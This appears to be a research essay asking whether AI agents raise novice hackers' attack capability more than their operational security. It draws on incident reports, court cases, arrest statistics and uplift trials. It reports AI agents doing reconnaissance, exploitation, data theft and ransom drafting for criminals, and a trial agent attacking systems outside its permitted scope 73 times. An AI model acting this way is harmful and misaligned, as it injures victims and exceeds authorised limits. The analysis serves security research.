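# Does AI raise novice attackers' capability more than their operational security?

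## What operational security is and how it differs from attack skill

Operational security (opsec) is the set of habits and measures an offender uses to keep others from tracing an operation to a real person. Attack skill is the ability to break into a computer system and do what one came to do. Language models that write and run code now supply a good deal of attack skill to people who have little of their own. Whether they also supply opsec affects how many of these attackers police can find, whether the fear of arrest deters anyone, and how much harm a careless beginner can do before someone steps in.

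Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a case from June 2026. Researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 sessions that one attacker had run with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both are AI agents, which are language models that run commands and use tools over many steps towards a goal set by the user. The attacker often typed little more than "recon this". The Claude agent then looked for exposed services, wrote code to exploit their flaws, checked that the access worked and collected data. For each successful target, it also drafted a report estimating the dollar value of the stolen data. The sessions document break-ins at 14 or more companies but don't confirm that the attacker made any money.

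He looks like a novice attacker, meaning someone who could not have carried out the attack without AI or a skilled partner. OALABS also wrote that he "appeared" to lack the technical ability, but a record of what someone asked for is weak evidence of what he could have done unaided.

The mistakes that exposed him had little to do with hacking. He had copied the agents onto someone else's server, and the owner noticed the intrusion, downloaded the attacker's whole working directory and gave it to the researchers. The directory contained session logs, which record a user's prompts to an agent and the agent's replies and actions. He had once asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which gave his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. Later, while checking whether someone had broken into one of his own machines, he confirmed his home IP address. The researchers concluded from this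 and other evidence that he was probably a young man in Addis Ababa.

Other attackers have accidentally exposed such logs. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this* describes a large collection of their prompt logs from machines that ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) described hackers of all skill levels using these models, so carelessness with logs may not be limited to novices.

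Besides the log on the attacker's disk, a second record may exist elsewhere, depending on how the attacker reaches the model. Programs usually connect to a commercial model with an API key, a secret code that gives access to an AI company's models and bills the key's owner, and the prompts then pass through the company's systems. If the attacker downloads an open-weight model, whose files are available to anyone, and runs it on their own computer, the model's developer doesn't see the prompts. A company's record may also point to the wrong person. The copy of Claude in the OALABS case was stolen and had earlier belonged to a software developer, and the directory held other stolen copies.

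### Detection, identification and arrest

People often say that a hacker "got caught" without specifying whether they mean detection, attribution or arrest. Detection is noticing that an intrusion is happening or has happened. Attribution is working out who is behind it, to the level of a country, a group or a named person. Identification is attribution to a named person. To make an arrest, police must be able to prove the case and physically reach the suspect.

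An attacker can fail completely to avoid detection and still escape identification and arrest. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an attacker who used at least two commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which are network firewalls, in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Amazon's analysts found the server that hosted the malicious tools. The attacker had also left unencrypted attack plans, victims' configurations and source code on the same publicly accessible infrastructure. The analysts rated the operational security "Inadequate" and could reconstruct the methods in detail. They could say much less about the attacker, whom they described as a Russian speaker of low-to-medium skill, apparently motivated by money and working alone or in a very small group. They give no name and report no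 arrest.

So a poor opsec rating in a threat-intelligence report may reflect how visible the operation was far more than the attacker's chance of going to prison. The OALABS evidence was more identifying because it included a résumé and a home address on the internet, which together probably point to one person, but Help Net Security reports no arrest.

In The Record's interview *How law enforcement can stay a step ahead of hackers*, Erik van de Sandt of the Dutch National Police's high-tech crime unit said that police investigating cybercrime know which offences took place but struggle to find out who committed them. In traditional crime, they generally know who the criminals are and struggle to prove what they do. Private security companies often have a better view of victims and of the servers used in attacks, but he says they work for efficiency, while police must check each assumption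 until they can state it as fact. Police can therefore treat a researcher's confident guess at a name only as a lead. When a suspect is in a country from which extradition is difficult, which van de Sandt says happens regularly, police may have to settle for seizing assets or disrupting servers.

### Offenders as people with something to protect

The official definitions of opsec were not written with criminals in mind. The glossary entry *operations security (OPSEC)* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as a process for denying potential adversaries information about one's capabilities and intentions. The process has five steps: identify critical information, analyse threats, analyse vulnerabilities, assess risks and apply countermeasures. The US Navy's *OPSEC Terms* summarises this as protecting your information from the "bad guy".

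*Deviant Security: The Technical Computer Security Practices of Cyber Criminals* (2019), van de Sandt's doctoral thesis at the University of Bristol, starts from the observation that suspects face threats too, including the police, and so need security of their own. Van de Sandt calls their practices "deviant" because they frequently depart from the standards that legitimate organisations follow, though many are not crimes in themselves. The practices run through the whole life of an offence, from preparation to the period after it. A break-in can be over in an afternoon, but the offender needs to stay unidentified for as long as anyone might investigate.

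The thesis explains these practices by combining technical security principles with microeconomics. A heading in the book based on it describes security's function as "an asset to protect assets". On this view, an offender uses resources to acquire protection, and people will acquire different amounts of it. Van de Sandt also holds that such security has become widely available and is a prime cause of police difficulties in investigations, but that every method of offending still has weaknesses, some of them unavoidable.

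These findings may not apply to novices, because van de Sandt's *The deviant security practices of cyber crime* (2021) draws on confidential police sources about some of the world's most serious and organised cybercriminals. A young man who pastes his résumé into the same tool he uses for burglary is not in that group. In NIST's terms, he seems to have failed at the first step, identifying critical information, because he did not treat the log as critical.

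### Why attack skill may be easier to borrow

Capability uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with AI than with ordinary tools and web search. Opsec uplift is how much AI reduces an attacker's chance of being identified. There are decent reasons to expect capability uplift to be larger, the most basic being feedback.

An attacker usually learns right away whether an attack step worked. The FortiGate attacker's notes record repeated failures because the target had patched the service, the port was closed, or the flaw did not apply to that version of the operating system. The attacker usually responded by moving on to a softer target. An opsec error gives no such immediate feedback, and some offenders first learn of one when they are arrested. When the OALABS attacker asked for help with his résumé, he presumably got a better résumé, and the mistake had no consequence until a stranger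 read the log, when it was too late to take it back.

The same gap in feedback may affect the models. In *StealthBench*, Dawson and Wood (2026) hypothesise that training rewards an agent for finding and demonstrating a vulnerability without penalising the traces it leaves. Their tests do not separate training from other causes, such as the prompt or the software around the model. In one example from their own field, an agent hunting for bugs on a company's site found a valid API key, then put the raw key into a file upload that went into the target's server logs. The company replaced the key within hours.

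Repetition also improves an attacker's chance of breaking in while making it harder to stay anonymous. Suppose an attacker tries 100 targets with a 1% chance of getting into each. The chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and one may be enough. Now suppose the attacker also has a 1% chance on each of 100 days of leaving a trace that leads to their name. The chance of leaving at least one is again about 63%, and one is enough to identify them. If AI halved the daily risk but the attacker stayed active for twice as long, the total risk would still be about 63%. These figures are invented, and real lapses are not independent (a person who reuses a nickname tends to reuse it everywhere), but they show how an attacker can have better daily habits and still face the same chance of identification over a career.

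Operational security also covers what offenders do away from the keyboard, or at least away from the agent, such as moving money, boasting, reusing old names and depending on accomplices. Asked for typical mistakes, van de Sandt told The Record about the offender who cannot tell his girlfriend what he does for a living, sets rules about his computer anyway, and finds that she has used it for personal things. Van de Sandt's other favourite example was an elaborate protective scheme that is brilliant in theory but fails because a partner cannot be bothered to follow it. Good advice from a model would not obviously have helped in either case.

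The feedback argument could be wrong, or at least overstated. Van de Sandt also describes a complete underground economy in security products and services for criminals, so they can already buy part of their opsec, and software could perhaps provide what they now buy as a service. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 hacking challenges. It solved 40% of those that tested operational security and 6.25% of those that tested the exploitation of vulnerabilities, the reverse of what we would expect from the feedback argument. They suggested this may be because the opsec challenges depended less on long runs of perfect syntax.

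I would not read much about arrest into that result, or much about the present balance. — 

### Three readings of the question

placeholder

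## How hackers were identified and arrested before AI assistance

To judge whether AI has made attackers easier or harder to catch, we need to know how police caught them without it. Technical traces rarely include a legal name, so investigators have to connect something the offender did during the crime to something they did under their own identity. They do this in a few common ways.

The simplest link between a crime and an offender is a nickname or email address that appears both in the crime and in the offender's ordinary life. Connection logs show which IP address reached which server and when, and an internet provider can often match the address to a customer. Police can also trace the offender's payments for things such as rented servers, and the money taken from the victim. Accomplices can inform or testify, and undercover officers can pose as accomplices. A seized server or forum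 gives police its users' messages, logins and files. Some offenders also talk about their crimes, to boast or just to join the conversation.

### Aleksanteri Kivimäki and the Vastaamo records

Nearly all of these routes appear in *Tuomio R 23/3965* (Länsi-Uudenmaan käräjäoikeus, 2024), the judgment in which a Finnish district court convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki of stealing the patient database of Vastaamo, a psychotherapy company, and extorting both the company and its patients. Vastaamo had left the database reachable from the internet without a password. On 26 November 2018, Kivimäki connected to it for just under four minutes and copied records on about 33,000 people.

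Vastaamo didn't notice the theft for 22 months, and learned of it on 28 September 2020 only because Kivimäki emailed the company to announce it. Two days later he demanded 40 bitcoin, then worth about €366,000. Police took over the correspondence and paid 0.1 bitcoin as a decoy. When the company refused to pay the ransom, he began publishing 100 patients' records a day on a site on Tor, a network that conceals where its users and servers are.

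On 23 October he mistakenly uploaded the whole home directory of the administrator account on the server he was using, instead of the next 100 records. The file stayed online for an hour and 41 minutes, and police downloaded it in that time. It contained the fingerprint of the cryptographic key that gave access to the server, and an IP address in London. The key led to another server, in a Finnish data centre, and from there rental records and connections led to 19 more. Police seized the first of these within three days. Someone had already wiped the main server, but a backup survived on a machine in Germany that police seized in July 2022.

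Much of the evidence tying the servers to Kivimäki was older or more ordinary than the upload. The London address belonged to the flat where he lived, and that summer he had used the same connection to book a hotel and to pay for OnlyFans with his own card. He had also paid rent on many of the servers with his own credit card. One server held a photograph from his private life, and several contained the nickname "ryan", by which many acquaintances knew him. He also discussed the leak on a Finnish message board under another nickname, which he admitted was his. He once pointed readers there to the extortionist's thread seven minutes after the extortionist had saved a copy of it.

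The clean-up also left evidence that, over about an hour and a half on the day of the bad upload, someone connected from the London flat, deleted the file, checked how many people had downloaded it and changed the contact email at the hosting company. Police later traced the decoy payment through two changes of currency to Kivimäki's bank account. A defence expert accepted much of the tracing but thought it uncertain that the money had reached that account, which the court found very likely. Kivimäki said that several colleagues had shared the key, but a business partner testified to having had a personal key and never sharing it.

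The district court wrote that no single piece of evidence proved his guilt, and it convicted him on the evidence as a whole. It also found that he had very good technical skills and had tried to lower his risk with encrypted connections and aliases. The hotel booking had been harmless for months and became evidence only after police learned from the upload which connection to examine. An offender can thus accumulate lapses without apparent consequences until one error lets police search for the rest, which complicates the view of opsec as a separate risk each day.

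The Helsinki District Court had ordered his detention in October 2022, two years after the upload. The Star's *Finnish hacker imprisoned for accessing thousands of psychotherapy records and demanding ransoms* (2024) reports that French police arrested him in February 2023 near Paris, where he was living under a false identity. The arrest came more than four years after the break-in.

An appeals court released Kivimäki in September 2025 because he had already spent so long in custody, according to The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach*. The same court raised his sentence to six years and 11 months in February 2026. When the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal that July, police issued a wanted notice. His lawyer thought he was abroad, according to Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026). Kivimäki has denied the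 crimes throughout. He may have had help, since a second key was in use during part of the work, and MTV Uutiset reported that prosecutors had charged a man living in Estonia with aiding the attempted extortion of Vastaamo.

### Infiltration and ordinary witnesses

The investigation of Ross Ulbricht relied more on people inside the operation. Ulbricht created Silk Road, an online drug market that handled about $183 million in sales between 2011 and 2013, according to Patterson Belknap's *A Long Journey Through “Silk Road” Appeal*. Like a hacker, he needed to keep his online identity, "Dread Pirate Roberts", separate from his real one, although he did not break into other people's systems. UNODC's *United States of America v. Ross William Ulbricht* describes how agents posed as buyers and sellers, found low-level administrators, encouraged them to cooperate and took over their accounts.

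Investigators identified Ross Ulbricht partly through an old post. According to the FBI's 2013 criminal complaint, an account called "altoid" promoted Silk Road on forums in January 2011, and that October the same account asked job applicants to write to a Gmail address made up of Ulbricht's first and last names. The address had been public for almost two years when agents arrested him in a San Francisco library on 1 October 2013. His laptop contained evidence that he was Dread Pirate Roberts.

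Many cases don't involve this much detective work. In *Inside out*, Hutchings and Collier (2019) describe how a security camera filmed a British bank clerk taking a man into an interview room, where the man attached a device that gave remote access to the bank's systems. A court convicted the 24-year-old clerk of fraud, but Hutchings and Collier describe the man as unidentified. Though they don't say who planned the scheme, the case shows that police can arrest an insider without identifying the person who brought the equipment.

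### Arrests as a share of offences

Police solved all of these cases, at least in part. Estimating how many they don't solve requires counts of both offences and arrests, and both counts are poor. In *To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 report for the US think tank Third Way, Eoyang, Peters and colleagues combined arrest figures from separate sources. State and local police reported 581 arrests for hacking in 2016, and the Secret Service reported 251 for cybercrime. The researchers assumed that the FBI's number was similar to its 105 arrests in 2014 and 49 in 2015. They put the total at 871 to 927, although these figures add up to 881 to 937, and divided it by the number of complaints that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received in 2016.

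ITPro's *Less than 1% of computer hacking offences resulted in prosecution in 2019* reports a count by the law firm RPC that gives nearly the same rate for the United Kingdom. The table shows the numerator and denominator of each figure. The third row divides the Third Way arrests by a narrower count of complaints from the same report.

| Source and year | Counted on top | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
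| Eoyang and colleagues, US 2016 | 871–927 arrests | 298,728 complaints to the FBI | about 0.3% |
| Same, adjusted for unreported crime | Same arrests | Six times as many incidents, since about one victim in six reports | about 0.05% |
| Same, serious incidents only | Same arrests | 193,700 complaints of serious breaches or attempts | about 0.5% |
| ITPro, UK 2019 | 57 prosecutions under the Computer Misuse Act | 17,600 reported hacking cases | about 0.3% |
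| FBI clearance rate, property crime, 2016 | Cases in which police arrested, charged and referred someone for prosecution | Reported cases | about 18% |
| FBI clearance rate, violent crime, 2016 | Same | Reported cases | 46% |

The agreement between the American and British figures is weaker evidence than it appears. The American complaints include identity theft and other offences for which local police might arrest someone without recording the arrest as hacking. The British figure leaves out prosecutions under other laws, and Hutchings and Collier note that many British cybercrime cases go to court under fraud or data protection statutes. Both figures also divide one year's enforcement by the same year's offences, although a case like Kivimäki's takes several years to get from offence to enforcement.

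The comparison with burglary or assault is even weaker, because a clearance rate counts solved cases, while the Third Way rate counts arrested people. In the Vastaamo case, The Record reports that more than 24,000 people told the authorities about extortion demands. One arrest for 24,000 reports is a rate of about 0.004%, but the clearance rate would be close to 100%, because that arrest would count as solving nearly all the reported cases.

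So none of the cybercrime rates measures a particular hacker's chance of arrest. Third Way's own *2020 Reader's Guide to Understanding the US Cyber Enforcement Architecture and Budget* blurs this by stating that fewer than 1% of "malicious cyber actors" are ever arrested, when the underlying data are about incidents. If each offender produced 100 complaints, the 2016 total would come from about 3,000 people, and 900 arrests would be 30% of them. If each produced five, there would be about 60,000 offenders, and the same arrests would be 1.5%. Nobody has a good estimate of the real average, and the number per offender probably varies enormously between someone who guesses an ex-partner's password and someone who runs ransomware.

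Third Way's *The Need for Better Metrics on Cybercrime* returns to counting incidents and concedes that the data are incomplete. The data still support a weaker but useful baseline claim that, well before AI agents, the great majority of reported incidents led to no recorded arrest.

### Who ends up in the arrest records

The Cambridge Computer Crime Database lists people whom police identified. Hutchings and Collier analysed its 736 entries for the United Kingdom from 2010 to 2018, which came from news reports and police press releases. After they removed acquittals and dropped charges, 702 remained, including some people whose cases were still open.

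Of the cases that could be classified, 53.8% required no particular knowledge of computer systems, and 67.1% of all cases involved at least one alleged co-offender. These figures don't fit the image of the hacker as a lone technical expert. The average age was 32. However, 23.5% of the classifiable cases took place at or through the offender's work, where a person can misuse a login they already hold. The figures imply that 56% of cases outside the workplace did require technical knowledge, so low-skill cases are a majority only when insiders are included. A person who looks up a neighbour in a company database is also a poor proxy for a novice attacker breaking in from outside.

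Police officers and staff made up 34% of the workplace offenders. Novara Media's *Police 100 Times More Likely Than Average Person to Be Convicted*, which analysed the same database, found that police accounted for 53% of cybercrime convictions in one six-month period. Their share of all cybercrime is probably lower. Hutchings and Collier suggest that police forces may be better at detecting misuse of their own systems and more willing to prosecute it, while private employers may deal with offenders quietly.

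Geography distorts the sample as well. Hutchings and Collier think purely domestic crimes may be more likely to lead to investigation and prosecution, since cross-border cases require cooperation between police forces. Hutchings's *Cambridge Computer Crime Database* also excludes people whom British police arrest for extradition. The timing of arrests depends on police plans too. Early in 2016, Hutchings had found no new arrests or charges since mid-December. She predicted that police were preparing many arrests for a short, coordinated campaign, and did not take the gap as a sign that crime had fallen.

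### How far arrests overstate carelessness

All of this is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because we mostly learn about offenders who made mistakes. To illustrate its size with invented numbers, suppose police arrest 10% of careless offenders and 1% of careful ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 offenders, depending on how many are careless.

| Careless share of all offenders | Careless people arrested | Careful people arrested | Careless share of arrests |
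|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| 20% | 20 | 8 | 71% |
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| 80% | 80 | 2 | 98% |

If *p* is the share of offenders who are careless, and careless offenders are *r* times as likely to be arrested as careful ones, then the careless share of arrests is *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*). The gap between that share and *p* is largest when carelessness is fairly uncommon. For example, if one offender in five is careless and *r* = 10, about 71% of those arrested are careless.

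The formula can also be used to estimate what share of all hackers are careless from their share of arrests, but only by assuming a value for *r*. If 91% of arrested hackers were careless, the true share would be 77% with *r* = 3, 50% with *r* = 10 and 25% with *r* = 30. I know of no way to estimate *r* from arrests alone, since the calculation also requires data on hackers who were never caught.

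Deciding who counts as careless is also difficult. Every identified offender left some trace, which tends to look like a blunder once a prosecutor has explained it to a court. A researcher who relied on court judgments alone might label almost all of these offenders careless, including people who took more precautions than most of those still at large.

### Skilled offenders and simple errors

Kivimäki would be hard to classify in such a study. The upload that exposed him looks like a beginner's mistake, and according to the charges it came from a faulty command in a script meant to release the records in daily batches. Yet the court considered him highly skilled, and he had a 2015 conviction for similar online crime. Ulbricht remained free and ran Silk Road for almost two years after posting his own name.

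Skilled hackers evidently make simple mistakes too, so a simple mistake is weak evidence that a suspect is inexperienced. Suppose 95% of arrested novices and 90% of arrested experts had made one, and that arrests were split evenly between the two groups. Learning that a suspect had made such a mistake would raise the probability that they were a novice from 50% to 51%. An investigator could better distinguish the two by looking at how the person handled the intrusion, or at what they could do without help.

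The clumsiest offenders are also not always the first to go to prison, because police choose which cases to pursue. ITPro reports that RPC attributed the low number of British prosecutions to a lack of police resources and to the government's focus on large attacks with national security implications, which left smaller cases unsolved. A novice who breaks into a small firm and leaves a home address in the logs may be easy to identify and still never hear from the police. Kivimäki had thousands of victims and drew national attention, which must have helped sustain a search that lasted years.

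Arrest records are good evidence of how hackers are identified. They show that one error can expose several older ones, that ordinary records such as a card payment can matter more than malware, and that accomplices are a constant risk. They aren't enough to estimate a novice's chance of arrest, because that also requires a count of the novices who weren't arrested. They also can't show that novices have worse opsec than experts, unless police are equally successful at finding and pursuing novices and experts who take the same level of care.

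Arrest records might be somewhat more useful for showing change over time. If careless offenders stay ten times as likely to be arrested as careful ones, the distortion affects earlier and later arrests equally, so a doubling of the true odds of carelessness would double the odds among arrests. But if half of all offenders were careless at first, the careless share of arrests would rise only from 91% to 95%, or by about two people in a sample of 50.

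## How much AI raises what a novice attacker can do

Long before AI agents, people who couldn't write an exploit could still break into computers by running other people's scripts, paying for criminal services or working with someone more skilled. If a novice could have managed the same break-in with a free tool and an evening of searching, the capability uplift from an agent is only the time it saves.

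### Where AI fills in for missing skill

An intruder has to find targets, break into them, write or adapt tools, fix what breaks and make sense of what they steal. These tasks require different skills, and a novice who can do most of them may still fail. An AI agent can attempt all of them, which is much of its value to someone working alone.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an early case in which a criminal used Claude Code against possibly 17 or more organisations in one month, including government bodies and healthcare providers. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access gateways and sorted the results by country and technology. Inside victims' networks, it searched for important servers, collected passwords and rewrote tools that security software had blocked.

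The agent also sorted the stolen data, which takes little hacking skill but a lot of time and some business knowledge. It read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, then wrote ransom notes asking for between $75,000 and $500,000. It also wrote "profit plans" that compared extorting the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing people named in it.

This criminal was less clearly a novice. They had given Claude a file setting out their preferred methods and how to rank targets. Writing such a file takes a good deal of knowledge, though they may have copied it or had a model write it. Anthropic also wrote that people with few technical skills had used AI to develop ransomware, which would previously have taken years of training. It found North Koreans in remote programming jobs who seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without Claude.

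Later cases show in more detail how AI helps people adapt known exploits. Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, recovered the files of a French-speaking operator who had used AI to turn public research on a web-software flaw called React2Shell into a system for stealing passwords and access keys. Talos rated this person an intermediate attacker but only a novice-to-intermediate programmer, and saw no sign of original vulnerability research. The system could run against thousands of websites, although some of its features didn't work as advertised.

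AI's help with fixing errors may matter as much as its help with writing the first version, since beginners often end up with code that doesn't run. Another man in Talos's collection built a bulk-email system by telling a model what he wanted. When the system broke, he told the model to "figure out what is exactly wrong". The model was often fixing faults that its own earlier changes had caused. It never fixed the system's broken message signing, and Gmail eventually began to limit the mail. But the man noticed when the delivery statistics made no sense, because he knew the email business well.

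### The FortiGate campaign

Early in 2026, the FortiGate attacker, whose files Amazon found on a public server, got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in under six weeks. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker exploited any flaw in the firewalls. The attacker looked for devices whose management pages were open to the internet and tried common passwords, which worked on devices that required only a password.

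Each firewall's configuration file then gave the attacker recoverable passwords and a map of the network behind it. The attacker used AI to write scripts that decrypted and organised these files, and another program that surveyed the victim's network and picked out the important machines. AWS inferred AI's role partly from the source code, where comments merely repeated function names and more work had gone into formatting than substance. The program did what the attacker needed but failed in unusual cases. AWS wrote that so many custom tools would normally point to a well-resourced development team.

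In several organisations, the attacker copied the complete database of user credentials. They also targeted backup servers, which can be a step towards ransomware, though AWS does not report that they deployed any.

The attacker struggled when a network differed from the plan. The AI-generated plans included accurate commands, time estimates and expected success rates, but the attacker could not compile a custom exploit or work out why one had failed. They once gave an AI service the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for step-by-step directions to systems they could not reach. Their final notes on one victim called its key systems "well-protected". They usually left such networks for easier ones.

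The figure of 600 is a better measure of the attack's reach than of its damage. It counts devices, some organisations owned several of them, and AWS does not say in how many organisations the attacker got beyond the firewall.

It is also hard to say how much of the FortiGate campaign needed AI. Talos describes a Turkish-speaking operator who had access to 814 copies of Deluge, a file-sharing program, mostly through its default password, and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. The operator used AI across their servers, but the recovered conversations do not connect it to the mining tools. So a moderately competent person may be able to exploit bad passwords on hundreds of machines without much help from a model. In the FortiGate campaign, AI more likely helped with the work after the login, such as reading the configurations, mapping company networks and planning what to do inside them.

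### How far prior skill decides the result

The session logs in Talos's August 2026 study come from people writing malware, people scaling up criminal operations and people hunting for vulnerabilities, some of whom were probably doing legitimate work. Talos rated several operators' skill from what they had typed and built.

One of the least skilled users knew little about programming and had a model build a tool for flooding servers with traffic. This person already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs. The basic tool worked, but they couldn't maintain it without the model's help, and the model had begun to refuse. Another user asked for critical bugs of every kind at once and urged the model to "be creative", without suggesting where to look.

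A Brazilian operator in the middle of the range knew the common testing tools but had to ask how to run the code the model wrote. Their agent tried around 1.9 million passwords against a website and found none that worked.

The strongest operators used a framework called Hephaestus, which carried out whole intrusions, from reconnaissance to persistent access, without a human operator. It ran several campaigns over a few months and compromised multiple targets, mostly in Southeast Asia.

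Talos concluded that an actor's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. That seems right for its cases, but uplift is the difference between what someone achieves with AI and what they would achieve without it. Suppose AI takes a novice from 0 to 30 on some scale and an expert from 80 to 100. The expert still does far better, but the novice has gained more. Talos also rated people's skill from the same files that showed how their projects turned out, so an operator whose project went badly may have looked less skilled than they were.

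### Trials with and without AI

Measuring uplift requires comparing similar people with and without AI. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports such a trial, which the UK AI Security Institute commissioned to study lower-skilled attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND gave AI tools to a randomly chosen half of them.

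In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) later summarised the trial as showing a statistically insignificant uplift. Even with AI, participants generally struggled and almost never solved the harder challenges.

The trial could easily have missed a benefit from AI smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, especially within a single skill tier. With about 78 people in each half, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, which is about 22 percentage points for a challenge that half of the participants solve.

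*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists other hazards of such trials. People in the control group may use AI anyway, which would shrink the measured effect, and a developer may update the model during the trial. The guidelines also recommend treating a single study as evidence about one combination of people, tasks and model.

That advice matters here because the models changed so fast. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the UK institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task AI could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The institute measures length by how long a human expert would take. At that rate, the length would have grown by a factor of 2^(7/4.7), or about 2.8, in the seven months between the start of RAND's trial and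 April 2026.

Sperisen and colleagues compared AI agents with humans and concluded that, as of April 2026, AI had made offensive capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the UK institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. These results are about agents, so applying them to novices assumes that a novice can start the agent and will not interfere with it.

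A trial with experienced people gives some idea of what a human adds to an AI agent. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 40 penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, into 20 pairs with similar experience. They randomly gave one member of each pair Claude Code running on a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to attack identical copies of a simulated company network. Experts then checked each reported weakness and scored it by severity. The researchers also ran the same agent once without a human.

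| Measure | With AI | Without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | one run only |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | one run only |
| Mean number of accepted findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | no |
| Attacked systems outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | yes, 73 times |

The person with AI outscored their partner in 18 of the 20 pairs. This is a large effect, but only one person in each group came from the lowest of the four experience levels, and both of them had worked on real testing projects.

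The last column of the table matters more for novices, because the unattended agent scored nearly three times the average of experienced people working without AI. A novice who only started the agent might therefore outscore many professionals. But the agent never got past the company's outer systems. It kept working on one application, where it found many real weaknesses, none of which got it any further. Another agent stalled on the same application until its tester told it to go back to a different one, and from there it got into the internal network.

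Knowing when to give up on a line of attack takes judgement, which the FortiGate attacker seems to have lacked inside a difficult network. Human involvement doesn't guarantee this judgement, as one tester with AI scored only 12, far below the agent on its own. A more capable model than the one in this trial might need less steering.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) did study a beginner, but only one, who was also one of the two researchers. She was a computer science student with about six years' experience operating and engineering systems, but none in hacking competitions, where contestants solve security puzzles to find a hidden piece of text. She worked through such puzzles with an AI agent for almost a year. The researchers compared her performance on five puzzles from Austria's national competition with the reports of 29 people who had tried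 the same five.

The researchers concluded that AI made it easier for her to get started by giving her an overview and some structure, and that she tried many strategies but spent little time on each. They sensibly ran no significance tests, because she was only one person. The comparison couldn't have isolated the effect of AI anyway, because only 31% of the 29 people said they had no experience using AI in their work.

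In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues built a benchmark of eight attacks that a low-skilled person might realistically attempt. It tests whether models from mid-2025 would help with the parts of a harmful task, but not whether a beginner could then put the parts together, which Talos's cases suggest many would find difficult.

### The sceptical view from cybercrime forums

If AI were turning many novices into capable hackers, we might expect them to talk about it. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched for such talk in 97,895 threads from cybercrime forums, dating from November 2022 to December 2025. Two researchers coded 3,203 of the threads by hand, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

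They found that beginners got little from AI coding tools that ready-made scripts didn't already give them. They saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new vulnerability. Most of the people who benefited could already code, and used AI where they would once have looked up an error message. AI had made more difference to spam websites, social-media bots and romance scams, where people were already making small profits from heavy automation.

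The researchers later extended their data to July 2026. From January, large numbers of forum members began using Claude for general coding, but many newcomers complained about the results. Hughes and colleagues still found no evidence of major disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime, "despite a small number of widely-reported cases".

Their best argument is that having a model write a tool isn't uplift if the novice can already download a better one that works. They also warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. Amazon, Cisco and Anthropic all sell security products or AI, so the warning applies to most of the field evidence.

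Hughes and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that if novices had made real gains, a market in tutorials and add-ons would have appeared on the forums. Their own data suggest why it might not have. When people asked for automated bots that could browse online marketplaces, others generally told them to use mainstream AI products. An intruder who can type "recon this" and get a result has little reason to buy a tutorial or ask a forum for help. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that successful users may keep quiet and that open forums don't show what happens in closed groups.

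They also credit AI companies' safeguards with making misuse harder for beginners, while Talos found that safeguards stopped few of the operators in its logs. Both could be right, because someone who gives up after a few refusals may complain on a forum but is less likely to leave behind a server of malicious projects for Talos to find.

The 2026 cases show that AI can help people with little skill. The FortiGate attacker got into company networks, and another intruder's agents breached at least 14 companies. Researchers learned about both from files on servers, which a study of forums would not have examined. But a handful of cases can't show that such attackers are common. The forum study is better evidence on that question, and it suggests they were not common up to mid-2026.

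### Speed, number of victims and difficulty of target

AI could help a novice attack faster, attack more victims or attack better-defended ones, and the evidence for each is different. Much of the disagreement about how much AI helps novices comes from treating these as one quantity.

In the clearest measurement of speed, testers studied by Yu and colleagues produced 2.7 times as many accepted findings in eight hours with AI as without it. No comparable figure exists for novices. The criminal in Anthropic's report may have attacked 17 organisations in a month, but nobody knows how fast that person worked before using AI.

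The number of victims depends on how many targets an attacker tries and what share of the attempts succeed. That share can be below 1%. The French-speaking operator had a list of 9,180 web hosts and collected data from 54, or about 0.6%. The Turkish-speaking operator tested more than 8,800 copies of another file-sharing program and got into 68, or just under 0.8%. At those rates, an attacker who wanted 600 victims would have to try roughly 80,000 to 100,000 targets. That requires software, which AI can write for an attacker who doesn't know how to program.

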